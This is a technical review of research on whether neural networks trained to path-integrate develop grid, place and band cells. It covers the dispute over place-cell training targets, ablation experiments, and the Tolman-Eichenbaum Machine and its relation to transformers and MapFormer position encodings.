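Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of recurrent unit, activation function, training algorithm, random seed and output target, among other settings. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. They focused on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which biased the search towards finding them.

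Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few passed this lenient test for grids. None of the networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place-cell activity developed grid cells, although some had high-scoring units whose pattern was triangular but did not repeat. Grids appeared reliably enough to study only with one version of the centre-surround target, the difference of softmaxes. A softmax scales a set of values so that they add up to one. This gives the narrow and broad bumps the same total, which makes the long waves cancel.

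According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group published that they used differences of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used differences of softmaxes. Networks trained on the published target developed no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried many other amplitudes within the range where the theory predicts lattices, and most of these networks scored no better than blurred noise. In a dense search close to the softmax version, one of 1,086 runs scored higher than networks trained on the softmax target, and two other runs with its settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

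The grids that did appear had other problems. Almost every network had a single grid module, whereas rodents have several. The grid spacing increased with the width that the researchers had chosen for the target bumps, so it could not count as a prediction about the brain. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic by varying the size of their fields and giving some cells several fields, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared.

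The proportion of networks with grids depends on which settings a researcher includes in the search, so it is not a general probability that grids will develop. The comparison between targets is much stronger evidence, because changing the target made grids appear or disappear even though the task stayed the same and the networks learned it with every target. Thousands of networks also path-integrated without any grid cells, which confirms that a lack of them is almost no evidence against path integration.

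### Reply and rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, summarise and answer that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By the critics' account, Sorscher and colleagues treated the objection as a complaint about undisclosed fine-tuning and held that the 2019 theory already explained when grids do and do not appear. They also argued that the difference-of-softmaxes target is robust to changes in width and that Gaussian targets can produce lattices with suitable settings. They released new code to support the claim about Gaussian targets.

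Schaeffer and colleagues objected most strongly to how the earlier results had been presented. The theory describes the wave structure of the targets and applies equally to networks that receive no velocity input, so in their view it cannot link grids to path integration. They have a point, because one of the highlights of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues states that networks trained to path-integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells, without mentioning the target. However, the short summary on the same page calls centre-surround outputs essential, and the 2019 paper had already pointed out that the patterns depend sensitively on the shape of the place cells. The two sides disagreed more about which ingredient to emphasise than about the experiments.

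They did disagree about some facts, most clearly about Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new code trained an LSTM with a dropout layer, similar to that of Banino and colleagues, instead of the simple network used in the earlier papers. The LSTM produced square lattices, but these disappeared with less dropout or none, though the network path-integrated equally well. In the simple network, Schaeffer and colleagues tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres in steps of 2.5 and found no lattices beyond what blurred noise would give. This conflicts with the square lattices that Sorscher and colleagues reported for the simple network in 2019.

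The findings on the width of the softmax target are easier to reconcile, since they can both be right if grids are stable within a narrow range of widths and vanish outside it. The reply showed grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20. They repeated their search with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and again found that grids depended strongly on the width.

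Schaeffer and colleagues also reported that making the units non-negative raised the scores for square lattices even more than those for hexagonal ones in the same networks, which they took to contradict the theory. But Sorscher and colleagues had noted in 2019 that when the task is spread across many hidden units, the units use a wider range of wavelengths, which allows combinations of waves other than the equilateral one. For example, two equal waves at right angles and a shorter diagonal wave form a square lattice that also has high peaks and shallow troughs. The result therefore counts against the simple prediction of hexagons more than against the whole theory.

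Another problem for the theory is that real place cells may not resemble the targets. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of place cells to check the theory's assumptions that the population covers space evenly, so that its correlations are the same everywhere, and that each cell has a centre-surround field. Neither assumption appeared likely to hold in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington regard this as much more serious than the need for fine-tuning, because evolution could have tuned the brain in the same way but could not have used a target that the brain does not contain.

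### Grids without a place-cell target

If the training targets produced the grids, the next step was to remove those targets or add another requirement. Xu and colleagues, in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), added isotropic scaling (equal changes in activity for equal small steps) as a training requirement. Their network developed hexagonal grids and could path-integrate. In a comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce, Gaussian targets led to lattices with this requirement but not without it.

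A requirement of this kind can also filter wavelengths. Dorrell and Whittington analysed a version in which distances between codes must match distances in the room, but only for positions within a certain range of each other. Waves of intermediate length again do best, and the researcher's choice of range determines which lengths count as intermediate. The researcher may therefore still influence the spacing even without centre-surround targets.

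In 2023, Schaeffer's group trained a network with no position target. Each velocity it received selected the matrix that updated its activity, which was non-negative and had a fixed overall size. Dorrell and Whittington list three added losses, which are quantities that training minimises. A separation loss pushed the codes of different positions apart, a conformal loss made distances between codes follow distances in space, and a third loss limited how much of the available activity the network used. The network developed several modules, each with its axes aligned, which no network trained on centre-surround targets had done. The separation loss was probably crucial, because it uses the nonlinear measure of code quality under which several modules are optimal.

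This result is good evidence that requiring an efficient, path-integrating code can produce grid modules without anyone putting a lattice into the targets. It is weaker evidence that a brain or a network facing an ordinary task would face the same requirement. In the "No Free Lunch" paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had already suggested that non-negative activity, path integration, a very large capacity, error correction and an even spread of information across cells might together be enough to produce grids. They published this list before the new result, but they based it on what theorists knew about grid cells. A researcher who did not know that grid cells exist might not have chosen these losses.

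### Predicting sensations instead of positions

Wang and colleagues gave their network a more natural task, predicting what it would sense next. The simulated animal walked around an arena 220 centimetres wide, where each of 1,024 sensory signals varied smoothly from place to place. At every step, the network received the current signals with some of them masked, along with the animal's speed and how far it had just turned, and had to predict the full set of signals at the next step. It received no coordinates or place-cell targets.

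Half of the 2,048 units received this input directly, and the other half received it only through connections within the network. Following Dale's law, which holds that a neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it projects to, 80% of the units were always excitatory and 20% always inhibitory. The units' activity was noisy and non-negative. Wang and colleagues fixed the bias terms at zero, so no constant shifted a unit's activity up or down.

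Wang and colleagues counted 307 place-like units and, at a grid-score threshold of 0.3, 58 grid-like units, most of which received no direct input. The grid-like units formed only one module, and their average autocorrelogram had six clear outer peaks. These peaks would have blurred if the units' spacings and axes had varied widely, so they are some evidence that the units shared a lattice in addition to having high individual scores.

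The number of grid-like units varied much more between random seeds than the number of place-like units. Across ten seeds, the networks had 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units (mean ± standard deviation) and 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold for grid-like units to 0.1, the count in the original network rose from 58 to 542. They explain that the lower threshold includes units with locally triangular fields that bend near the walls, and suggest that the stricter threshold may account for part of the variation between seeds.

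That is plausible, but a threshold of 0.1 also makes it easier for smooth random maps to pass. The comparison with blurred noise is especially important here because the sensory signals were blurred random fields, so a unit that merely combined a few of them could have a map with several evenly sized blobs. Wang and colleagues' other criteria, including a minimum of four firing fields, rule out some chance matches but not all. They also used the lower threshold when they varied noise, masking and the rate of activity decay across 1,000 settings, so the claim that both cell types occur together across this range depends on the looser definition. Place-like units appeared under nearly all the settings. Grid-like units were more common with more noise and did not appear when the masking was heavy.

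The grids also depended on details of the circuit. When Wang and colleagues let each unit have both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the number of grid-like units among those without direct input fell from 58 to 3, and the others had irregular blobs or stripes. When they let the network learn its bias terms, which they had fixed partly because these can substitute for inhibition, no unit passed the threshold of 0.3. Place-like units still appeared among the units with direct input.

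Both cell types still emerged when the motion signal was removed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network can infer its movement from changes in its sensory signals. This may be so, but a network that senses its surroundings at every step always has landmarks, and it can predict the next signals without adding up its movements. Heavy masking should make a running estimate of position more useful, yet grid-like units failed to appear under heavy masking. Masking also makes the task harder to learn, so this is only weak evidence that the grids were not integrating movement. Testing whether the network can path-integrate would require withholding the sensory signals after training and checking whether it could track its position from motion alone.

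### Where the dispute stands

Experiments from both sides support the conclusion that training a network to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells. Something else must favour an intermediate spacing, whether centre-surround targets or a requirement about distances. Non-negative activity then favours triangular lattices over other patterns. Wang and colleagues offer a possible natural source for such a requirement. Neighbouring places produce similar sensations, so learning to predict sensations should favour similar codes for neighbouring places.

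Requiring a model to path-integrate aligns its hexagonal maps but does not create them. Dorrell and Whittington compare models that share a coding objective but differ in whether they have to path-integrate. Without path integration, the units develop hexagonal maps whose axes fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, an arrangement nobody has observed in animals. When the models do have to path-integrate, the axes line up and the units form a module. This holds for both the centre-surround targets of Sorscher and colleagues and the distance-matching requirement. So the "No Free Lunch" group was right about where the lattice came from, and Sorscher and colleagues were right that path integration and grids are connected.

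Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the field largely agrees that grid cells are a precise, path-integrating code for position under biological limits. They have a stake in the debate, since both helped to build models in it and the nonlinear measure they credit with producing several modules is their own. But they had Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer read drafts of the review, so researchers from both sides had a chance to object.

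They acknowledge that it is still unclear which constraints are necessary, particularly in standard recurrent networks, where researchers have found it hard to obtain several modules. They also know of no trained network with the conjunctive cells that appear to shift the grid pattern in the brain. Networks whose update matrix changes with each movement cannot have such cells, because the movement acts through the matrix and no unit has to represent it. Standard recurrent networks could have them, but the ones researchers have analysed appear to path-integrate mainly with band cells.

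## Do the grid-like units do the position tracking?

If the grid-like units in a trained network hold its position estimate, removing them should disrupt its position tracking. Schøyen and colleagues tested this in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells are responsible for path integration...* (2023). Dorrell and Whittington report that a standard recurrent network could still path-integrate without its grid cells, and that band-like cells it had also learned seemed to do the path integration.

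Later experiments confirm that band cells matter, but some of them give the grid-like units a larger role than this result suggests.

### Cutting inputs and removing units

Pettersen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, trained two networks of limited capacity with the distance-matching requirement. A feedforward network only had to encode position, while a recurrent network had to meet the requirement during path integration. Both developed grid-like units, but the recurrent network also developed band-like ones.

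They then cut the velocity inputs to different groups of units in the recurrent network. Groups with higher grid scores contributed less to path integration, and the band cells appeared to be much more important. However, a unit without velocity input still receives activity from other units and passes activity on. The experiment therefore indicates where information about movement enters the network, but a grid-like unit could still help hold the position estimate or deliver it to the output.

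Redman, Acosta and colleagues, in *Not so griddy* (2024), removed whole units and got a different result. They trained five recurrent networks to track one agent, with centre-surround place cells as the target. They gave each unit a grid score, a border score for activity along the walls, and a band score they devised themselves. Removing the units with the highest grid scores raised the position error significantly more than removing random units did, and so did removing the units with the highest border or band scores.

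So the grid-like units in these networks did contribute to position tracking. But the experiment could not cleanly separate the contributions of the groups, because the units with the highest border and band scores also had some grid structure in their maps. Removing the "band units" therefore also removes part of the network's grid pattern.

Redman and colleagues also trained networks to track two agents at once, using the speed and direction of both. These networks had lower grid scores than networks trained on one agent, and many of their best grid-like units had honeycomb-shaped maps instead of separate peaks. They still tracked both agents to within 10 centimetres on nearly half of 5,000 test paths. Their error was also below 10 centimetres when tracking only one agent, which they had not been trained to do. Networks trained on one agent were off by about a metre when tracking two. So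 weak grids didn't prevent accurate tracking. The two-agent networks were also less sensitive to losing any one group of units, though slightly more sensitive to losing border and band units than other groups.

In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi and colleagues (2021) found that units of no named type mattered about as much as grid and border units in a trained path integrator. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a recurrent network that learned to path-integrate without grid-like units. Its recurrent units were mainly active along walls, and its output units were place-like.

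### How band cells could track position

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (2025), Chu, Wu and colleagues traced how velocity information moves through a trained network. They sorted the units by their activity maps, cut the connections between groups, and analysed the groups' dynamics as attractors. The band cells received the velocity information first. They then carried out path integration together with the grid cells, which output the location.

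Dorrell and Whittington explain this as splitting one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Each population of band cells forms a ring attractor, like the one that represents heading in the fruit fly, but the position of the bump of activity on the ring represents how far the agent has moved along one direction. Movement at right angles to that direction does not move the bump.

Suppose one ring tracks movement east and another tracks movement along a line 60 degrees north of east. Each completes a full turn for every 60 centimetres travelled in its direction. If the agent walks 30 centimetres east, the first ring makes half a turn. The walk covers only 15 centimetres in the second ring's direction, so that ring makes a quarter turn. Any given walk turns each ring by the same amount wherever it starts, so the two rings have a movement operator for every step.

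A cell on the first ring is active whenever the bump reaches it, which happens along north–south stripes 60 centimetres apart. A cell on the second ring is active along stripes tilted by 60 degrees. If a third unit receives input from both cells and is active only when both are, its firing fields lie where the stripes cross. These crossings form a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 69 centimetres. Other pairs of cells, one from each ring, produce the same lattice with different shifts. Together, the units that receive input from these pairs form a grid module, and none of them needs its own velocity input.

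In this arrangement, all the grid-like units inherit their axes and spacing from the same rings. This helps explain why requiring a network to path-integrate aligns those axes, even if other units do most of the integrating. So an aligned module is still good evidence that a network path-integrates, but it doesn't establish that the module itself adds up the movements. The lattice may form because it helps produce the output, since Dorrell and Whittington attribute it to the training objective, which favours waves of intermediate length.

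The route that Chu and colleagues found can also reconcile the results of Pettersen's and Redman's groups. Cutting the grid units' velocity inputs should do little harm if velocity enters through the band cells, while removing the grid units entirely should damage the output. This route is harder to reconcile with a network that path-integrates without its grid cells. Such a network's output may also draw directly on the band cells. In the design that Redman and colleagues used, every recurrent unit can connect to the output, so position information does not have to pass through the grid units.

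Some path-integrating networks must track position without separate band cells. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) mentions a model in which all the cells were grid-like. In models with a different update matrix for each movement, the matrix can act on the grid code directly. The evidence that band cells do the integrating comes from standard recurrent networks and does not apply to every network with a grid module.

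### Position-tuned units in networks that do not navigate

Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, questioned whether position-tuned cells have any special role in spatial tasks. They used networks designed to recognise objects in photographs, which process each image separately and receive no velocity input. They placed a simulated agent at 289 positions on the floor of a virtual laboratory and fed the networks 24 views from each position, each facing a different direction.

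Many units met the criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, and most showed a mixture of these response types. Untrained networks with random weights also contained such units. Linear probes trained on views from 30% of the positions estimated position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at the remaining positions, with errors far below chance.

Luo, Mok and Love then excluded the most strongly tuned units and trained new probes on the rest. Decoding hardly got worse, even when they excluded a large proportion of these units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units the original probe had weighted most heavily made decoding worse than this, but probes could still recover some information about position from the rest.

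*eLife* published three reviews with the paper, and two of the reviewers thought its conclusions went too far. One pointed out that the units' tuning was weaker than that of real place cells and that most units also depended on heading, which suggests that they were responding to particular views. The other noted that rodents' navigation cells persist in the dark, where a vision network would have no visual input. The third found the paper's argument convincing but asked why the analysis left out grid cells. The authors replied that they were offering a null model against which researchers should test claims about special cell types, and were not trying to explain the brain.

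The experiment is useful as a null model. If a random network given views of a room contains place-like units, finding such units in a network that receives sensory input from its surroundings is little evidence that it has learned a code for space. This applies to the place-like units in the network that Wang and colleagues trained to predict its sensory input.

The exclusion test, however, can't determine whether a network uses its position-tuned units. Excluding a unit from a probe leaves the network itself unchanged, and these networks had no navigation task on which performance could drop. The test measures how widely information about position is spread across the units. One reviewer similarly argued that researchers would have to make the network navigate and then damage the tuned units to find out whether they matter for navigation.

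### What ablation can get wrong

Even in a network that does navigate, redundancy can make important units look useless. If a network holds two copies of its position code and either is enough to produce the right output, removing one does no harm, but removing both stops the network from tracking its position. A researcher who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The two-agent networks may be partly like this, since Redman and colleagues interpret these networks' resistance to damage as a sign of a more distributed code. Removing several groups of units together, as well as separately, would help to reveal such redundancy.

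Ablation can also make unimportant units look important. Suppose a unit's activity always stays close to 4 and carries no information about position. During training, the units it feeds adjust their weights to that constant input. Setting the activity to 0 then pushes those units into states that never occurred in training, and in a recurrent network the disturbance can build up from step to step until the network loses track of its position. Setting the unit to its average activity instead would avoid this error, but could still produce unusual combinations of activities.

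Comparing targeted removals with random ones controls for general damage only if the random units are similarly active. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* reports a network in which a large fraction of the units were silent or had no clear spatial tuning. If Redman and colleagues' one-agent networks also had many silent units, a random sample would include many whose removal changed nothing. Almost any group selected for its clear activity maps would then look important by comparison. That could partly explain why removing the top grid, border or band units did more damage than removing random ones. A fairer comparison would match the random units to the targeted ones by average activity.

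Whole units may also be the wrong thing to remove. The maps of band cells and grid cells are made of the same waves, so removing a grid unit removes one contribution to several waves that other units still carry. Sorting the units into types and removing one type at a time can therefore give a misleading picture of a computation that the types share.

Shifting the code in a controlled way would be more informative than removing units. A researcher could turn the first of the two rings of band cells forward by a quarter turn and leave the second alone. The shortest displacement that would normally produce this change is about 17 centimetres, in a direction 30 degrees south of east. If the network relies on the rings, its output should shift by the same displacement, and it should track later movements from the new position. Making the same change in the grid units alone, and then in the band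 cells alone, would help to determine which of them the rest of the network uses.

### Comparing networks with brains

In an experiment by Gil, Ancau and colleagues, mice with disrupted grid-cell firing were worse at path integration, even though their other position-related cells still worked. This contradicts the simplest prediction from a network that can track position without its grid-like units, which is that the mice would do just as well.

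It doesn't settle where in the brain the integration takes place, though. If a mouse's brain worked like the network Chu and colleagues analysed, disrupting its grid cells would also impair its navigation, because those cells would help with the integration and deliver the result. Peng and colleagues could decode the mice's accumulated movements from their grid cells, but they consider it an open question whether the integration happens within the grid-cell network or upstream of it. The brain could conceivably use a band-cell mechanism, since Redman and colleagues list band cells among the cell types of the medial entorhinal cortex. Chu and colleagues have proposed a neural circuit of this kind, with rings of band cells upstream of the grid cells.

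The measured wiring is better evidence that the brain's grid cells themselves take part in the integration. The connections between conjunctive cells and pure grid cells have the shifted pattern that attractor theory predicts, and rings of band cells would not need this pattern to update their position. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, and they consider the reason an open problem.

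A trained network can therefore match the brain in its task and activity maps but still fail to predict the effects of damage. Based on the network of Schøyen and colleagues, a neuroscientist would have expected the mice to find their way without grid cells. Such networks may still show which codes suit a task. Dorrell and Whittington value them as a quick way to try out hypotheses, but warn that a given result might be due to any of many choices in architecture, training or regularisation.

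Knowledge of the brain can also mislead researchers who study networks. If they found a module of grid-like units in a standard recurrent network and assumed that velocity acted on it as it does in attractor models of the brain, they could easily overlook the band cells. Chu and colleagues sorted their units by neuroscientists' cell types, but they identified the role of the band cells by cutting connections and tracing the velocity signal through the network.

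## Can a network learn separate codes for movement and for content?

Animals have to remember what is at each place, which helps them predict what they will find next, but a network trained only to report its position does not. A factored code represents position separately from sensory content, so rules about movement learned in one place still work in another. Several networks with such a code generalise far better than standard ones. But their designers built in much of this separation, so the results are better evidence that it is useful than that networks learn it on their own.

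### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) is named after Edward Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum. Tolman proposed that animals form cognitive maps, internal models of how places or items are related that let them infer relations they have not directly experienced. Eichenbaum studied how the hippocampus stores relations between things.

TEM moves around a graph, which is a set of locations joined by links. At each step it receives an action, such as "north", and an observation, such as "banana", and it has to predict the next observation. Whittington and colleagues placed the observations at random, so a location's neighbours gave no clue to what was there. They trained TEM on many environments that had the same kind of links but differed in size and contents. Each step has four parts:

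1. **Move.** TEM represents its location with a vector g. For action a, it multiplies g by a matrix W(a) and applies a nonlinear function σ, so the new vector is σ(W(a) g). The matrix for "north" is the same at every location.
2. **Predict.** TEM uses the new g to search its memory. What it observed when g was last similar becomes its prediction.
3. **Correct.** When the real observation arrives, TEM looks up where it has seen that observation before and uses the result to correct g, because errors in path integration build up.
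4. **Store.** TEM multiplies every element of g by every element of the observation vector. It stores the resulting vector of products, p, by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.

TEM's action matrices change slowly, over training in many environments, while its memory connections change at every step, with a separate set for each environment. Anything TEM carries over to a new environment must therefore be in the slowly learned weights, mainly the action matrices.

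For the memory to work, different locations must have different vectors, and a location must have the same vector whichever way TEM reaches it. The movement equation has the same requirements, but here they apply to any graph. In a family tree, "uncle" must change g in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but differently from "brother" followed by "father".

After training, TEM could draw inferences about new sets of items straight away. Given a sequence of items ranked from A down to E, it inferred that B is three above E. Given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it inferred that Bob's niece is Fran. On two-dimensional graphs, it correctly predicted what it would find when it returned to a location along a link it had never taken. Its accuracy depended on how many locations it had visited, not how many links it had taken.

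The results on new links are strong evidence of path integration. TEM couldn't have remembered the outcome of a step it had never taken, or predicted the observation from neighbouring ones. It also almost certainly uses its position code, because it searches its memory with this code.

### Which cells appeared, and what they are worth

Units in g resembled grid cells and band cells and kept their patterns across environments, while units in p resembled place cells and remapped. When the simulated animal tended to stay near walls or approach objects, g also developed border cells and cells that fired at a fixed distance and direction from any object.

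Some of these resemblances are largely due to TEM's design. Its grid-like units had several spacings, but Whittington and colleagues had divided g in advance into parallel streams, each with its own path integration and its own filtered version of the observations. TEM therefore does not show that a network can develop several modules unaided. Some of the training graphs also gave every location six neighbours, which may have encouraged six-fold patterns. The place-like units multiply a position signal by a sensory signal, so they were bound to respond only in certain places.

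This may be why Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) stated, in their paper on the route-planning model *REMI*, that no existing model had grid cells and place cells emerging together. They trained the grid cells in their own model to match simulated ones, so only the place cells emerged.

A prediction about real animals is better support for TEM as a theory of the brain. Neuroscientists had generally thought place cells remap at random. In TEM, a place-like unit can move to a new location only if its grid input is active there, so a place cell that fires together with a particular grid cell should tend to do so in the next environment too. Whittington and colleagues tested this with two sets of rodent recordings. They measured how active each grid cell was at the peak of each place cell's field, and correlated this activity between environments. The correlation was 0.32 across 115 pairs of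 cells in one data set and 0.27 across 64 pairs in the other, both higher than chance, compared with 0.31 in TEM.

### The same parts in a transformer

Each attention head in a transformer computes three vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. This comparison ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers also need a position encoding, a signal of where each token is in the sequence.

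Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that TEM's memory search is close to attention. They considered a single pass through the memory, left out the nonlinearity, and assumed that TEM learns to weight its memories equally. The retrieved observation is then proportional to

Σ (g_now · g_past) x_past

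which adds up all past observations x_past, each weighted by how similar the position code was at the time to the current one. The position code acts as both query and key, and the observation acts as the value.

The main remaining difference is that a transformer passes the similarities through a softmax, which exaggerates the gaps between them. If three memories have similarities of 5, 1 and 0, their shares of the total in TEM are 83%, 17% and 0%. With a softmax, they are about 98%, 2% and less than 1%, so the weaker matches interfere much less with retrieval.

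Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer of this kind, which calculated its queries and keys from position only and its values from observations only. Action matrices generated its position encodings step by step, whereas standard position encodings are the same for every sequence. The network learned much faster than TEM, although the comparison was not entirely fair, since nobody had optimised TEM's code for speed.

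The network's position encodings developed grid-like and band-like patterns. Whittington and colleagues also found place-like units by treating each stored memory as a neuron whose activity is the memory's softmax weight. Such a neuron is active where the network's position code resembles the one stored in the memory. Almost any code that differs enough between locations would produce this result, so these units are weak evidence about how the network tracks position.

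Whittington and colleagues say they base the link between transformers and models of the hippocampus on the mathematics, not on the resemblance between cells. This is a better argument because the derivation shows which parts of the two models play the same role. But it only connects two models, so what it implies about the brain depends on whether TEM, the hippocampal model, is a good theory of the brain.

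### Position as a sum of angles

TEM and its transformer version have two practical drawbacks. They have to multiply their matrices one step at a time, so they lose the parallel processing that makes transformers fast. They also receive actions separately from observations, but text doesn't come with its "moves" marked.

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) dealt with both problems by modifying rotary position encoding (RoPE), a popular method. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's place in the sequence. If a pair turns 30 degrees per token, it has turned 60 degrees at token 2 and 270 degrees at token 9. The comparison between the two tokens depends on the difference, 210 degrees, or seven tokens. Because the angle grows by the same amount with each token, RoPE treats every token as one step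 forward.

In a MapFormer, the size and direction of the step depend on the token. A small learned matrix turns each token's vector into a movement (two numbers for a two-dimensional map). The network converts this movement into an angle for each pair, then adds up the angles of all the tokens so far to get its position. If every token produced the same movement, the result would be RoPE.

Suppose that one pair turns 30 degrees for each step east and another turns 30 degrees for each step north. A walk around a small square then gives these sums:

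| Token | Angles added (east, north) | Sum (east, north) |
|---|---|---|
| east | 30°, 0° | 30°, 0° |
| cat | 0°, 0° | 30°, 0° |
| north | 0°, 30° | 30°, 30° |
| dog | 0°, 0° | 30°, 30° |
| west | −30°, 0° | 0°, 30° |
| frog | 0°, 0° | 0°, 30° |
| south | 0°, −30° | 0°, 0° |
| pig | 0°, 0° | 0°, 0° |
| east | 30°, 0° | 30°, 0° |

After the last move, the sum is the same as it was at "cat", so the network should predict "cat". It can do this even though "east" has never before followed "pig" in the sequence. RoPE would encode only that "cat" was seven tokens ago, and this distance would change if the walk included a detour.

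Two pairs are not enough in practice. In the simplest version of the model, the match between two positions is the sum of the cosines of their angle differences. At the end of this walk, the match is 2 for "cat" but still 1.87 for "dog" and "pig" and 1.73 for "frog". Adding two faster pairs, which turn 120 degrees per step, changes the match to 4 for "cat", 2.37 for "dog" and "pig", and 0.73 for "frog". The fast pairs separate neighbouring squares but repeat every three steps, while the slow pairs repeat only every twelve. Grid modules with different spacings complement each other in the same way.

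The units in these pairs are band cells by construction, so a MapFormer can path-integrate without any hexagonal pattern. Because its position is a sum, it can calculate every token's position in parallel.

Rambaud and colleagues built two versions, MapWM (for working memory) and MapEM (for episodic memory). MapWM rotates the queries and keys themselves, as RoPE does. MapEM keeps position in a separate vector and can multiply the match in position by the match in content.

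### Finding the moves in an unlabelled sequence

The main test was a walk on a grid, presented as one stream of alternating actions and observations, with nothing to mark which tokens were which. Each location was empty or held one of 16 objects, chosen at random, and the network had to predict the next token. Rambaud and colleagues scored only its predictions of observations at locations it had already visited, since it could not have predicted the others.

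In training, the grid was 64 squares wide, half the locations were empty, and each walk had 128 steps. In the hardest test, the grid was twice as wide, 80% of the locations were empty, and the walks were two or four times as long (the paper gives both figures). The table shows accuracy in two dimensions.

| Network | Conditions as in training | Longer and sparser |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with RoPE, one layer | 0.46 | 0.39 |
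| Standard transformer with RoPE, four layers | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Transformer with a selective token count, four layers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MapWM, movement limited to one number | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MapWM, movement of two numbers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MapEM, position only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MapEM, content only | 0.16 | 0.08 |

All the MapFormers had a single layer. The scores presumably exclude empty locations, because otherwise a network that always answered "empty" would be right about 80% of the time in the harder test.

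Comparing the versions helps explain the success. The selective token count (CoPE) can ignore observations, but it can only increase, so it cannot represent a step back. A MapWM that represents movement as a single number solved the same task perfectly in one dimension but failed in two. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the position code had the right number of dimensions for the space, as we would expect if the network used that code to navigate.

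Rambaud and colleagues also found that, in the trained network, observations produced almost no movement and opposite actions produced opposite movements. The values, which carry content, depended almost entirely on observations. Accuracy became perfect as soon as the network learned to update position from actions and not from observations.

The learned east–west and north–south directions were not at right angles. Slanted axes identify positions just as well as perpendicular ones, but a researcher looking for one direction per compass axis might have missed the code.

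The same mechanism also solved non-spatial tasks. When the network had to copy a sequence and leave out blanks, MapFormers remained perfectly accurate with twice as many blanks as in training, while the RoPE transformer's accuracy fell to 0.22. In a task with nested round and square brackets, an opening bracket moved the position one way and the matching closing bracket moved it back, and each bracket type had its own direction. One-layer MapFormers trained on sequences of 32 brackets succeeded on sequences four times as long, where the other networks failed.

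### What happened on ordinary text

The gains on text were much smaller than on the grid. Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapWM and a matching RoPE transformer five times each on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 19 is equivalent to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. MapWM reached 18.79 and RoPE 19.14, an improvement of about 2% that was consistent across runs.

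MapWM was not clearly better than RoPE at grammar. It scored 0.79 and RoPE 0.78 on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Rambaud and colleagues conclude that the improvement in perplexity probably does not come from better handling of syntax. They also note that they lacked the computing power to tune the rotation speeds and that both models needed more training, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains.

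Another possible reason is that MapFormers can compute positions in parallel only if the movements commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Angles add up to the same total in any order, which suits a grid, where east then north leads to the same square as north then east. But order matters in family relations, since one's mother's father is not one's father's mother, and it often matters for words in a sentence.

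Rambaud and colleagues therefore built a version with larger rotation matrices, which don't commute in general. On walks through family trees, this version scored 1.00 under training conditions and 0.91 on longer walks, compared with 0.72 and 0.61 for the ordinary MapEM and 0.49 and 0.40 for RoPE. But like TEM, it has to multiply its matrices in sequence, and the researchers did not train it on text.

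### Maps without a separate movement code

A network can also learn a map without separating movement from content. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that represents each observation with several states, called clones. If the model encounters the sequences A–C–E and B–C–D, it can use one clone of C after A and another after B to predict the next letter. In a room, different clones of "red" represent different red places. The model learns how likely each action is to lead from one clone to another and infers its position from its recent history.

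George and colleagues tested the model in a room with 48 locations but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, it had recovered the room's layout, although the actions were numbers with no stated meaning. It also combined two overlapping rooms, explored separately, into a single map and could plan routes between parts it had never travelled between.

The model has no movement operator. It stores the effects of "north" separately for each clone, as in a lookup table.

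The model of George and colleagues can reuse its map of one room to learn another. They kept the links it had learned in the first room and let it relearn only which observation belonged to which state. It learned the second room as soon as it had visited every location once, and it found shortcuts through places it had not yet visited. Like TEM, this approach separates structure from content, but the two rooms had the same layout. A larger room would need more states and links, whereas TEM uses the same matrices in rooms of different sizes.

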